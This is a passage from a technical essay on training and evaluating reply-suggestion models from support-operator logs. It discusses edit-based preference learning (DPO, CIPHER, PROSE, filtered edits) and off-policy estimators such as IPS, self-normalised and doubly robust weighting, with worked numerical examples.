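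Yet small edits may also be the most useful for training. *DCRM* (2025) proposes that a pair of texts is most useful when the differences that matter make up a large share of all the differences. By that standard, a suggestion and its edited version form an ideal pair when the only change is from "can" to "cannot". If an operator rewrites the whole reply to correct the same mistake, the change that mattered is harder to isolate in training.

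### The balance assumption

DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which describes someone comparing two finished replies. Editing is a different activity, because the operator produces one of the replies herself. Misra and colleagues show that DPO is still justified if operators edit in a particular way. Let $q(y' \mid x,y)$ be the probability that an operator turns suggestion $y$ into $y'$. Their balance assumption is

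$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

$\pi^*$ is the model that minimises expected edit cost while staying close to $\pi_0$. The assumption is that operators edit reply A into reply B more often than B into A, in proportion to how much more often $\pi^*$ would write B than A.

Suppose only two replies are possible, one blunt and one warm. The operator edits the blunt reply into the warm one 60% of the time and the warm reply into the blunt one 20% of the time. If the assumption holds, the ideal model writes the warm reply three times as often as the blunt one.

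A blunt reply and a warm one can end up as a pair in the log in two ways: the software suggested $y$ and the operator changed it to $y'$, or the software suggested $y'$ and she changed it to $y$. The probability that $y'$ is the final text, and so counts as preferred, is

$$\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid x,y)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid x,y) + \pi_0(y' \mid x)\,q(y \mid x,y')}.$$

In the example, if the software writes the blunt reply 80% of the time, 48% of messages go from blunt to warm and 4% from warm to blunt. The warm reply therefore wins 48 of every 52 pairs, or 92%. Using the balance assumption to replace the editing probabilities, and then the formula for $\pi^*$ with edit cost as a negative reward, reduces the fraction to

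$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right),$$

where $c$ is the expected edit cost. (The paper's own last line leaves out the division by $\beta$.) This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the reply that needs less editing as the better one.

#### When each reading should win

Misra and colleagues also assume that an operator has a chance of at least $\gamma$ of turning any suggestion into the best possible reply in a single edit. Under this assumption, they prove that one round of editing shrinks the distance between the software's replies and the ideal ones to at most $1-\gamma$ of what it was. At most a tenth of the distance remains if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and at most nine-tenths if it is 0.1.

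Incomplete edits matter most for fine-tuning, because the model learns to imitate the edited texts, including any remaining flaws, however many records it trains on. Fine-tuning should do well when operators fix nearly everything or when the suggestions were already close to ideal.

DPO can improve on the edited texts because it learns how operators tend to change a reply. The log must contain enough varied comparisons to judge the replies a new model might write. Reinforcement learning is the best choice when both of these conditions fail, provided the old model sometimes wrote good replies and the amount of editing follows a simple pattern.

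### Strong and weak editors

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to summarise documents and write emails. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user, with a hidden list of preferences for each kind of document, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A strong editor revised each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a weak editor revised it to satisfy only some of the preferences, chosen at random.

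The training data was 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of editor. The researchers tested each model for 200 rounds per task, always with a strong editor, and repeated the tests three times. They compared fine-tuning and DPO with two ways of combining them, but didn't run the reinforcement learning method because it was too hard to implement.

One combination added the two training objectives together. The other kept the fine-tuned model, the DPO model and the combined model, and chose among them during use. In round $t$ it used the model with the lowest value of

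$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $C$ is the total edit cost a model has incurred so far, $N$ is how often the system has used it, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of the second term. Subtracting that term favours models with few trials, so one unlucky draft doesn't rule a model out.

The table gives the average edit cost per word of the draft, where lower is better. The worst gap is how far a method fell behind the best one in its worst setting.

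| Method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.736 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.577 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.870 |
| Combined objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.161 |
| Choosing during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.159 |

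(Misra and colleagues apparently worked out the worst gap separately for each repetition and averaged the results, so it can be larger than the differences between the averages.)

In summarisation, fine-tuning behaved as the theory predicts. It reduced the amount of editing needed by over 40% when it learned from strong editors and by almost nothing when it learned from weak ones. The difference between strong and weak editors was much smaller for emails. DPO's email results were the same for both kinds of editor, which also fits the theory, but in summarisation with strong editors it did worse than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. DPO and the combined objective both tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before scoring.

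In summarisation, the combined objective did much better than either of its parts alone. Its fine-tuning term rewards the model for making the final text likely, which may have kept that text's probability from falling, as it can under DPO.

Choosing among the models had the smallest worst gap, but its lead over the combined objective was far smaller than the variation between repetitions. It led again, by 0.086 to 0.096, when a different language model played the user at test time. Choosing mainly protects against a poor result when it isn't known in advance what kind of editors produced the data, but it requires trying out the weaker models. It also judges models by how much their suggestions are edited, so with real operators it could favour a model whose mistakes are short.

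### An operator in a hurry

The balance assumption looks less plausible for an operator handling four chats at once. Suppose she corrects any wrong delivery date she notices and leaves everything else alone. She would rather sound warm, but she has no time to rewrite a reply that is accurate but blunt.

The assumption fails for dates because she corrects wrong dates and never makes right ones wrong. The balance equation can then hold only if the ideal model never writes a wrong date, but the formula for that model gives some probability to every reply the original model could write, including those with wrong dates. More generally, the equation requires editors to sometimes make replies worse, and at exactly the right rate. This failure probably does little harm, since DPO would still train the model to prefer right dates to wrong ones.

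Tone is a more serious problem. She never makes a blunt reply warm or a warm reply blunt, so both editing probabilities are zero and the equation doesn't reveal which she prefers. The assumption about $\gamma$ also fails, because whichever reply counts as best, she would never turn an accurate reply with a different tone into it. The theory's ideal model is meant to produce replies she would leave alone. Since she doesn't edit replies for tone, this criterion doesn't favor warm replies over blunt ones.

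Fine-tuning would make this slightly worse, because it would treat every blunt reply she sent as an example of how she likes to write. DPO compares the suggestion with the final text, which are equally blunt and differ mostly in the date.

The weak editors in the experiment were much more helpful than this operator because they chose at random which preferences to enforce. Every preference showed up somewhere in their thousands of edits. This operator never enforces certain preferences, so collecting more of her edits wouldn't reveal them.

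People seem to edit differently from the models used to simulate them. Gröner and Chiou had both people and GPT-4o edit summaries. Summaries for young children averaged 157 tokens after GPT-4o edited them and 88 after people did. GPT-4o tended to rephrase text that was already suitable, while people often just cut parts out. The people were told not to spend too long on each summary, but support operators are usually under at least as much time pressure.

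A company could find out what its operators leave unfixed by having them re-edit some of the suggestions they received earlier, this time with no customer waiting. Changes that appear only in the unhurried versions are preferences that the log doesn't record.

### Turning edits into written preferences

Training changes a model for everyone who uses it, but many edits reflect how one person likes to write. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed leaving the model as it is and keeping notes on each user instead. Their method, CIPHER, works in a loop:

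1. When a new task arrives, the program looks up the past tasks most similar to it and the preferences noted for each.
2. A language model merges these notes into one description, which goes into the prompt for the new draft.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is large enough, the language model writes a new note explaining why the user might have made it. If not, the program keeps the description it has just used.

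Small edits need separate treatment because a language model prompted to explain an almost unchanged text tends to infer that the user has no preferences.

GPT-4 played the user, again with hidden preferences for each kind of document. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. By round 19 it had noted that the user wanted encyclopedia articles in bullet points, but in the examples Gao and colleagues give, the question-and-answer format for film reviews doesn't appear until round 123. The notes had to match the kind of document, because a single description learned from the early rounds and used for everything made summaries need 35% more editing than no learning at all. An operator's habits in refund chats might likewise be a poor guide to how she handles complaints.

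Three people also edited some of the summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preferences in the prompt. But the researchers had told them which preferences to apply, so the test didn't show whether CIPHER could infer a person's own preferences.

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, argued against using edits as the source of evidence, because the draft influences what the user writes and a draft that is merely good enough gets no edits, so it provides no evidence. They also found that edit distance varied considerably between texts written to exactly the same preferences. Their method, PROSE, learns from texts the user wrote independently. It drafts a text from its current description of the user, compares the draft with what the user wrote, revises the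 description and tries again. Then it splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and drops any part that the user's other texts don't support. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER, though the user was again a language model. In a support log, the replies that operators wrote from scratch could serve as the writing samples.

Gröner and Chiou's experiment is a rare test of such methods on people. One group of participants received summaries written from a running list of their inferred preferences, another received summaries based on examples of their past edits, and a third received ordinary summaries. Both methods had helped simulated users after a single edit. Among the human participants, the examples brought no significant improvement across ten summaries, but the list did. However, everyone in the list group seemed to have edited mainly by cutting sentences, so the researchers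 didn't trust that result and concluded that neither method had helped. They could have missed a moderate benefit, because each group had only 8 to 13 people and the methods were simplified.

The examples of inferred preferences suggest one reason for the failure. The language model correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record how long the summaries had been, and later ones didn't get shorter. It also recorded little about what the person had removed or why.

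An advantage of a written description is that the person it describes can read and correct it. In two experiments with about 450 participants each, *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) inferred descriptions from people's choices in moral dilemmas and among films. Letting participants edit the descriptions made predictions of their other choices more accurate. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an assistant that organises seminars by email. When a speaker asks to present by video and no rule covers it, the assistant asks the organiser, then saves the answer as a written rule that the organiser can change later. The hurried operator could add "I prefer a warmer tone" to her description, a preference that her edits to suggestions would never have revealed.

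### Filtering edits before training

A company that trains one model for all its operators has the opposite problem, because it wants to leave personal taste out. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, describe how Airbnb does this for case notes, the internal record of what a customer wanted and what the company promised. A language model writes the notes as short bullet points during the conversation, and operators correct them. Corrections take effect at once, since they become part of the prompt for the next note. Airbnb is more careful about using them for training, because some edits reflect an operator's own preferences or the needs of one case. Each edit goes through three steps:

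1. A language model checks whether the edited note is correct and complete, and people review a sample.
2. If the note fails, a powerful language model rewrites it.
3. A language model and human reviewers compare the original with the new version, and Airbnb keeps the pair only if the new version is clearly better.

Airbnb then uses the surviving pairs for fine-tuning and preference training. On 1,200 test cases, this raised the completeness score from 0.824 to 0.842, while truthfulness was already close to perfect. The average of completeness, truthfulness and conciseness rose from 0.879 to 0.885, a small but statistically significant gain. Wu and colleagues compared this model with one trained on no edits, so the figures don't show how much the filtering contributed.

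The filter also keeps edits that improve the note by Airbnb's standards, and some of the notes it keeps are partly written by a language model. This suits a record that other operators must rely on, but the data reveal little about how operators like their notes.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) compared filtered edits with raw ones in *Actionable Feedback*, a study of 30,000 patient visits for which clinicians had edited notes drafted by software. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the software's inputs didn't support, such as a test result only the clinician had seen. Training a model on such edits teaches it to make things up, as does training it to copy operators' replies.

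Real edits weren't publicly available, so the researchers built a test from 5,821 hospital stays. They had GPT-5.5 revise AI-written discharge summaries to match the ones clinicians had written. Three small models trained on the raw edits covered more of what clinicians thought important, but their accuracy scores fell, in one case from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

Jeong and colleagues then split every edit into its smallest meaningful changes, undid those that the patient's records didn't support, and trained on the rest. This preserved most of the gains with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, and in eight cases they judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the one from the model trained on raw edits. In nine cases, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well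 supported as the untrained model's. Undoing single changes also keeps more useful corrections than discarding whole edits, since an operator may add a courier's promise and correct a wrong date in the same message.

Personal taste was much harder to filter out. The program that labelled edits as personal or general agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. Removing the edits labelled personal also reduced the gains of two of the three models, so some of those edits had probably been useful to everyone.

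A support company can see who else made the same edit, which a judge looking at a single edit can't. If thirty operators delete the same sentence from a suggested reply, the problem is probably the sentence itself, and the shared model should learn to leave it out. If one operator adds "Hiya" to everything she sends, the greeting belongs in the description of her own preferences. If only one operator makes a change, and only once, it most likely applies only to that case.

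## Correcting logged selections with propensity weights

A company with a new ranker wants to know whether operators would accept its suggestions more often than the old one's. A live trial would settle this, but it takes time, and customers suffer if the new ranker is bad. The old ranker's log is already available, but it records only how operators responded to the replies that ranker chose, in the positions where it put them. Statisticians call the task of judging one system from another's records off-policy evaluation.

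The standard tool is inverse propensity scoring (IPS), which gives each acceptance a weight of one divided by the probability that the log could have recorded it. An acceptance therefore counts for more in a position that operators seldom read than in a position they nearly always read.

### Two replies in the wrong order

Suppose the old ranker always put reply A first and reply B third for 1,000 similar messages. The example leaves out the second reply because it stays the same throughout. The company has already estimated how often operators read the reply in each position.

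| | Position | Chance that operators read it | Acceptance rate once read | Expected acceptances in the log | Acceptances after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | First | 0.9 | 0.20 | 180 | 200 |
| Reply B | Third | 0.3 | 0.40 | 120 | 400 |

The log holds 180 acceptances of A and 120 of B, so ranking by raw counts keeps A on top. Dividing each count by the chance that operators read the reply gives 180/0.9 = 200 for A and 120/0.3 = 400 for B. Operators who read B are twice as likely to accept it as those who read A.

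The company can use the same figures to answer its question about a new ranker. If the new ranker put B first and A third, operators would accept B 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.40) and A 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.20). That makes 420 acceptances per 1,000 messages, compared with 300 under the old ranker.

### Why the weights work

For message $x_i$, the old ranker put reply $s$ in position $k_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the operator accepted the reply and 0 if not. The IPS estimate of the reply's acceptance rate once read is

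$$\hat r(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{p_{k_i}},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that operators read position $k$. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average over all the logs that chance could have produced. For a single message,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{c_i}{p_{k_i}}\right] = \frac{P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{read})}{p_{k_i}} = \frac{p_{k_i}\, r(x_i,s)}{p_{k_i}} = r(x_i,s).$$

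The average over $n$ messages is therefore right too.

The first step assumes that operators accept only replies they have read. The second step uses the position-based model, so whether an operator reads a reply must depend only on its position, and whether they accept a reply they have read must depend only on the message and the reply. It also assumes the analyst has the correct value of $p_k$. The last step cancels $p_k$, which must be above zero because no weight can recover acceptances from a position that nobody reads.

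To predict how often operators would accept a new ranker's suggestions, the analyst multiplies each corrected acceptance by the chance that they would read the reply in its new position, $k'_i(s)$:

$$\hat V_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{s} c_i(s)\,\frac{p_{k'_i(s)}}{p_{k_i(s)}}.$$

In the example, each acceptance of B counts 0.9/0.3 = 3 times and each acceptance of A counts as a third of an acceptance, which gives the same total of 420. The formula also requires that the old ranker showed every reply the new one would show.

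Only accepted replies add to these sums. Joachims and colleagues, who used such weights in web search, point out that the analyst therefore never has to decide whether an operator rejected a reply or failed to read it. They also allow for mistakes, such as an operator accepting a reply that doesn't suit the message. The estimates then no longer measure how often a reply is suitable, but with enough data the best ranker still gets the best estimate, provided that mistakes are equally common in every position.

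### The price in variance

A weight of 3.33 magnifies chance as well as acceptances. If $q = p\,r$ is the reply's acceptance rate in the log, the standard error of its corrected rate is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

This gives standard errors of about 0.013 for A and 0.034 for B. The analyst can be confident about the order because the gap of 0.20 between the two rates is around five times its standard error. With only 100 messages, the gap would be less than twice its standard error, and the reversal could easily be due to chance. To estimate B's rate as precisely as A's, the company would need about 6,400 messages.

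Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates become less reliable as the propensities shrink. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) points out that propensities close to zero can put an estimate arbitrarily far from the true value.

### The chance of being read and the chance of being shown

Research on advertising and recommendation mostly uses a different propensity, the probability that the logging policy chose what it showed. Let $a_i$ be the whole suggestion set for message $x_i$, in order, and let $c_i$ now be 1 if the operator took any of its replies. If the old policy shows set $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ and the new policy with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$, the estimate is

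$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

The proof is the same as before, with $\pi_0$ cancelling in place of $p_k$. This version needs no model of how operators read, because it uses the observed acceptance rate of each set, which includes any effect the replies have on one another. But it does need a logging policy that sometimes shows the sets the new ranker would show. The old ranker in the example never put B above A, so these weights can't produce an estimate for the new order, whereas weighting by the chance of reading can.

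Suppose the company changes the old ranker so that it swaps A and B in a random 10% of messages. Out of a thousand messages, about 100 now have B on top and get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, while the other 900 get a weight of zero. Operators accept A or B in about 42 of the 100, and 42 × 10/1,000 gives the right answer of 0.42. The standard error is about 0.063, roughly twice that of the examination weights on a thousand messages in the original order, because nine-tenths of the messages have zero weight.

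Oosterhuis (2023) explains in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* why these weights rarely suit rankings. Correcting for every possible ordered set of replies would require a logging policy that gives each one a positive probability. With 100 candidate replies and three positions, there are 970,200 ordered sets, so most would have a tiny probability and a very large weight, and operators would see many poor suggestions during logging.

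The two probabilities can also work together. If the old policy puts reply $s$ in position $k$ with probability $\pi_0(k \mid s)$, the chance that an operator reads it is

$$\rho(s) = \sum_k \pi_0(k \mid s)\, p_k.$$

If the ranker had shown B third in a random 40% of messages and left it out of the rest, $\rho$ would be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The log would then contain about 48 acceptances of B, and 48/0.12 is again 400. This weight requires the policy to show each reply some of the time, but not to show every combination of replies.

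### Clipping

The simplest way to limit the variance is to set a floor $\tau$ under the propensities:

$$\hat r_{\text{clip}}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{\max(\tau,\, p_{k_i})}.$$

A propensity floor of 0.5 leaves A's estimate at 0.20. It lowers B's weight from 3.33 to 2, which cuts the standard error of B's estimated rate from 0.034 to 0.021 but also lowers the estimate itself from 0.40 to 0.24. With 1,000 messages, that drop outweighs the gain in precision. Clipping at this level would reduce the typical error in B's rate only if the log contained fewer than about 30 messages.

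An analyst has to choose the floor without knowing how much bias it will cause. Joachims and colleagues chose it by testing different values on held-out clicks. Clipping improved their rankers when training data was scarce. They describe clipping as one way of overestimating small propensities, which did less harm in their simulations than underestimating them. In *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues at Microsoft (2019) regard a cap on the weights as a stopgap and recommend collecting better data instead.

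### Self-normalised weights

In the log with random swaps, chance affects how many messages get the new order as well as how operators respond to them. The software might put B on top in 120 of the 1,000 messages instead of the expected 100. If operators accept a suggestion in 50 of those, IPS gives 50 × 10/1,000 = 0.50, even though they accepted only 42% of the swapped sets they saw. Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of messages:

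$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This gives 500/1,200 = 0.417, which in this simple case is the acceptance rate among messages where the old ranker happened to use the new order. The standard error falls from about 0.063 to 0.049, and unlike the plain IPS estimate, this one can't exceed 100%.

The self-normalised estimate has a slight bias, which disappears as the log grows. Self-normalisation is also awkward to use in training, because modern training programs process a log in small batches by adding up a separate term for each record, and the ratio can't be split into such terms.

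It has one clear advantage in training, though. A learning program can raise a ranker's plain IPS score by making the ranker choose whatever the log contains, good or bad, because the weights then add up to more than the number of messages. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* calls this problem propensity overfitting. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the incentive.

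The opposite mistake is possible when a new ranker can choose replies that the old one never showed. Suppose it uses the swapped order for half of the messages and suggests a new reply, C, for the rest. Plain IPS gives 0.21, as if nobody would accept C. The self-normalised estimate is 0.42, as if people would accept C as often as the swapped pair. Neither figure is based on evidence about C. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a learning program can increase its self-normalised score just by moving away from the logged data.

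Self-normalisation doesn't transfer directly to examination probabilities, either. *CaliCausalRank* (2026), an advertising paper, divides the weighted clicks by the sum of $1/p_k$ over all displays. If a reply always appears in the same position, the weights cancel. Reply A would get (180/0.9)/(1,000/0.9) = 0.18, which is its uncorrected acceptance rate. The divisor should include only the displays that operators read, but the log doesn't record which ones they read.

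### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst could also use the direct method, which needs no weights. The analyst trains a model to predict whether operators will accept a given set, then averages its predictions for the sets the new ranker would show. These predictions vary little from one log to another, but they may be badly wrong for sets the old ranker seldom showed, which are often the ones that matter.

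Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, combine the two approaches. They start from the model's predictions and use weighted records to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(x_i,\pi) + w_i\big(c_i - \hat m(x_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

Here $\hat m(x,a)$ is the predicted acceptance rate of set $a$, and $\hat m(x,\pi)$ is the average prediction for the sets that the new policy would show. Suppose the model predicts 0.40 for the swapped order. In the log with 120 swapped messages, the predicted number of acceptances is 48, and the actual number was 50. The two extra acceptances, with a weight of 10 each, add 20/1,000 = 0.02 to the predicted 0.40, so the estimate is 0.42.

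The name comes from the fact that the estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right. For a given set, the bias is the product of two errors:

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\hat\pi_0(a)} - 1\right)\big(m(a) - \hat m(a)\big).$$

If the log gives the probability of a swap as 0.12 when it was 0.10, and the model predicts an acceptance rate of 0.30 when the true rate is 0.42, the direct method is off by 0.12, IPS by 0.07 and the doubly robust estimate by 0.02.

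The cost is a second model, which takes data and work to build. A bad one can make the estimate less accurate than plain IPS. But the predictions don't have to be elaborate. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, replaced them with a single constant, $\beta$:

$$\hat V_{\beta} = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(c_i - \beta).$$

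They worked out the constant that gives the smallest variance, and in simulated recommendation tasks this estimate had lower errors than both the self-normalised and the usual doubly robust estimates. It also splits into separate terms, so it works with training in small batches. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) argues that corrections which add and subtract a term are better than dividing by the sum of the weights.

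#### When nobody knows what operators read

The doubly robust formula compares the prediction with what happened each time the software showed a set. Applying it to position bias is harder, because the event that matters, reading the reply, isn't in the log. Oosterhuis's solution is to use the average chance of reading at each position. For a reply with predicted acceptance rate $\hat r$, leaving aside trust bias and changes of position, the estimate is

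$$\hat r_{\text{DR}} = \hat r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i - p_{k_i}\hat r}{\max(\tau,\,p_{k_i})}.$$

Without clipping, $\hat r$ cancels out and this is ordinary IPS. With clipping, the prediction offsets most of the bias the floor introduces. If the model predicts a rate of 0.35 for B and the floor is 0.5, the estimate is 0.35 + (0.12 − 0.105)/0.5 = 0.38. Compared with clipping alone, the standard error is still 0.021, but the estimate is 0.02 too low instead of 0.16.

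Oosterhuis tested the method in simulations with public search data. When the simulated users saw five results at a time, the method needed fewer than a million logged interactions to train a ranker as good as the one IPS trained on a billion. Reply suggestions come in similarly short lists, but the simulated users behaved exactly as the click model assumed, and real users may not.

### Exploration as a source of propensities

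An analyst who has only a finished log may have to guess the logging policy's probabilities. If the company deliberately varies the suggestions, a practice engineers call exploration, its software can calculate each probability and store it with the record.

The crudest kind, known as epsilon-greedy, shows the system's favourite option most of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Karampatziakis and colleagues used it in Microsoft's customer-support bot, which sometimes answers a question by offering the customer two to four possible meanings and "None of the above". They found that it wasted most of the data. One way to measure the waste is the effective sample size,

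$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the log. The log of 1,000 messages with random swaps has an effective size of 100. With 20 options and exploration 10% of the time, each unfavoured option has a probability of 0.005 and a weight of up to 200. For a new policy that agrees with the old one half the time and otherwise chooses at random, Karampatziakis and colleagues calculate an effective size of 1% of the log. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting any estimate that falls below that level.

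A better approach is to explore mostly among options that might be good. Thompson sampling does this by keeping a range of plausible acceptance rates for each option. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) describes a version for yes-or-no outcomes, in which a reply with $s$ acceptances and $f$ refusals gets a Beta$(s,f)$ distribution. This distribution is centred near the observed acceptance rate and narrows as the counts grow. For each new message, the software draws one number at random from each reply's distribution and shows the reply with the highest draw.

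Suppose the software shows one reply at a time, and operators have accepted A in 20 of 100 displays and B in 4 of 10. B's distribution is higher but much wider, so its draw beats A's about 90% of the time, giving propensities of about 0.9 for B and 0.1 for A. The software can estimate these by repeating the draw thousands of times and counting wins. With ten times as many records and the same acceptance rates, A would win less than once in a thousand messages. Thompson sampling stops showing replies that look bad, which helps operators but leaves few records for anyone who later evaluates a ranker that favours A.

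Microsoft's engineers used a simpler method in which they ordered the options by a rough score, gave each position a fixed weight, and chose an option with probability proportional to its weight. This produced much more reliable estimates than epsilon-greedy. They also found that training each new policy to stay close to the old one could increase the effective sample size fivefold without much effect on the average outcome.

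Their experience shows how easily recorded probabilities can go wrong. Other rules in the bot sometimes overrode the policy's choice, which made it hard to work out the probability of what the customer saw. The engineers also tied the random choice to an ID and the text of the question, so that customers who repeated a question would get the same answer. When the ID began arriving empty in a large share of the data, their offline results became unreliable.

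A support company that uses ASAPP's or Google's log format would have to calculate and store these probabilities itself.

### A test with three positions

ZOZO, a Japanese fashion retailer, has released a log that researchers can use to check these estimators against real behaviour. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) describes a week in which the retailer's website recommended three items at a time. For each visit, the site randomly used either Thompson sampling or a policy that picked items at random, and it recorded the probability that each item would be shown in each position.

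The researchers used records from Thompson sampling to estimate the random policy's click rate, then compared the estimate with the policy's actual rate, which was 0.35% in the campaign covering all items. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Estimator | Error with 10,000 records | Error with 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.190 | 0.049 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.164 | 0.051 |
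| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| Doubly robust, large weights shrunk | 0.077 | 0.032 |

With 10,000 records, the typical error of IPS was more than half the rate it was estimating. The direct method did much better on the small log but did worst on the large one. The doubly robust method with shrunken weights had the lowest error on both, but in separate campaigns for men's and women's items, the direct method had lower error on small logs. Saito and colleagues conclude that the right estimator depends on the amount of data, and that analysts still need a reliable way to choose one.

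The estimates for reply suggestions should be less noisy than those for clothing clicks, because operators accept suggestions far more often than shoppers click on clothes. Ten thousand records contain about 35 clicks at a click rate of 0.35%, but 3,000 acceptances at an acceptance rate of 30%.

*Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) examined one of the three positions in the same data and found that the relative appeal of the 80 items changed within the week. The log can't show whether the items, the audience or the neighbouring items caused this. There were only about three clicks per item per day, so the changes are also hard to measure. Propensity weights correct for what the old policy showed but not for changes in appeal over time, so last Monday's acceptance rate may not apply next month. A support company could face the same problem if a courier strike made the apology more useful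 than the tracking link.

### From an estimate to a training loss

An estimate of how well a ranker would do can also guide the training of a new one. The idea is to search for the ranker that places accepted replies as high as possible, with each acceptance weighted by one over its propensity. If $s_j$ is the reply accepted in record $j$, $q_j$ is the chance that the operator read it in its old position, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that grows with the rank, the quantity to minimise is

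$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{1}{q_j}\,\lambda\big(\text{rank}(s_j)\big).$$

Suppose the penalty is the rank itself and the new ranker orders only A and B. Without weights, the total penalty is 180 × 1 + 120 × 2 = 420 with A first and 180 × 2 + 120 × 1 = 480 with B first, so training would keep A on top. With the weights, the total is 200 × 1 + 400 × 2 = 1,000 with A first and 200 × 2 + 400 × 1 = 800 with B first, so the ranker learns to put B first.

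One obstacle remains. A ranker gives each reply a score $f(x,s)$ and sorts the replies by score. A reply's rank stays the same under most small changes in the scores and then jumps, so a training program gets no hint about which way to adjust them. Agarwal, Takatsu and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank*, replace the rank with a smoother quantity that is never smaller:

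$$\text{rank}(s_j) \le 1 + \sum_{s \ne s_j} \max\big(0,\; 1 - [f(x_j,s_j) - f(x_j,s)]\big).$$

Each other reply adds nothing to the sum if the accepted reply beats it by at least one point, and adds more the further the accepted reply falls short of that. The training loss is then

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{1}{q_j}\,\lambda\!\left(1 + \sum_{s \ne s_j} \max\big(0,\; 1 - [f(x_j,s_j) - f(x_j,s)]\big)\right).$$

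The loss is never lower than the weighted penalty it replaces, so minimising the loss also limits that penalty. The loss works for both simple scoring formulas and neural networks. The designer chooses the penalty. Oosterhuis argues for deriving it from how people read and click, which for reply buttons would mean penalising each position according to how seldom operators read it.

Joachims and colleagues tested an earlier version, which used the rank as the penalty, on the search engine where they had run their swaps. They trained one ranker with weights and one without on about 7,200 clicks from three weeks of use. They mixed the two rankers' results on the same page and counted which ranker's results users clicked more. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It also beat the engine's hand-tuned ranker by 87 to 48, with 83 ties.

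In the researchers' simulations, extra clicks hardly helped the unweighted ranker because they repeated the same bias. The weighted ranker kept improving with more clicks until it performed almost as well as one trained on complete expert ratings. On small logs, though, the unweighted ranker did better unless the researchers clipped the weights.

### Text written by language models

Drafts from a language model can have such extreme weights that a handful of them dominate the estimate. A draft's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between two models multiply. If a new model makes each token of a 50-token draft 10% more likely than the old model did, the draft's weight is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. If it makes each token 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.005.

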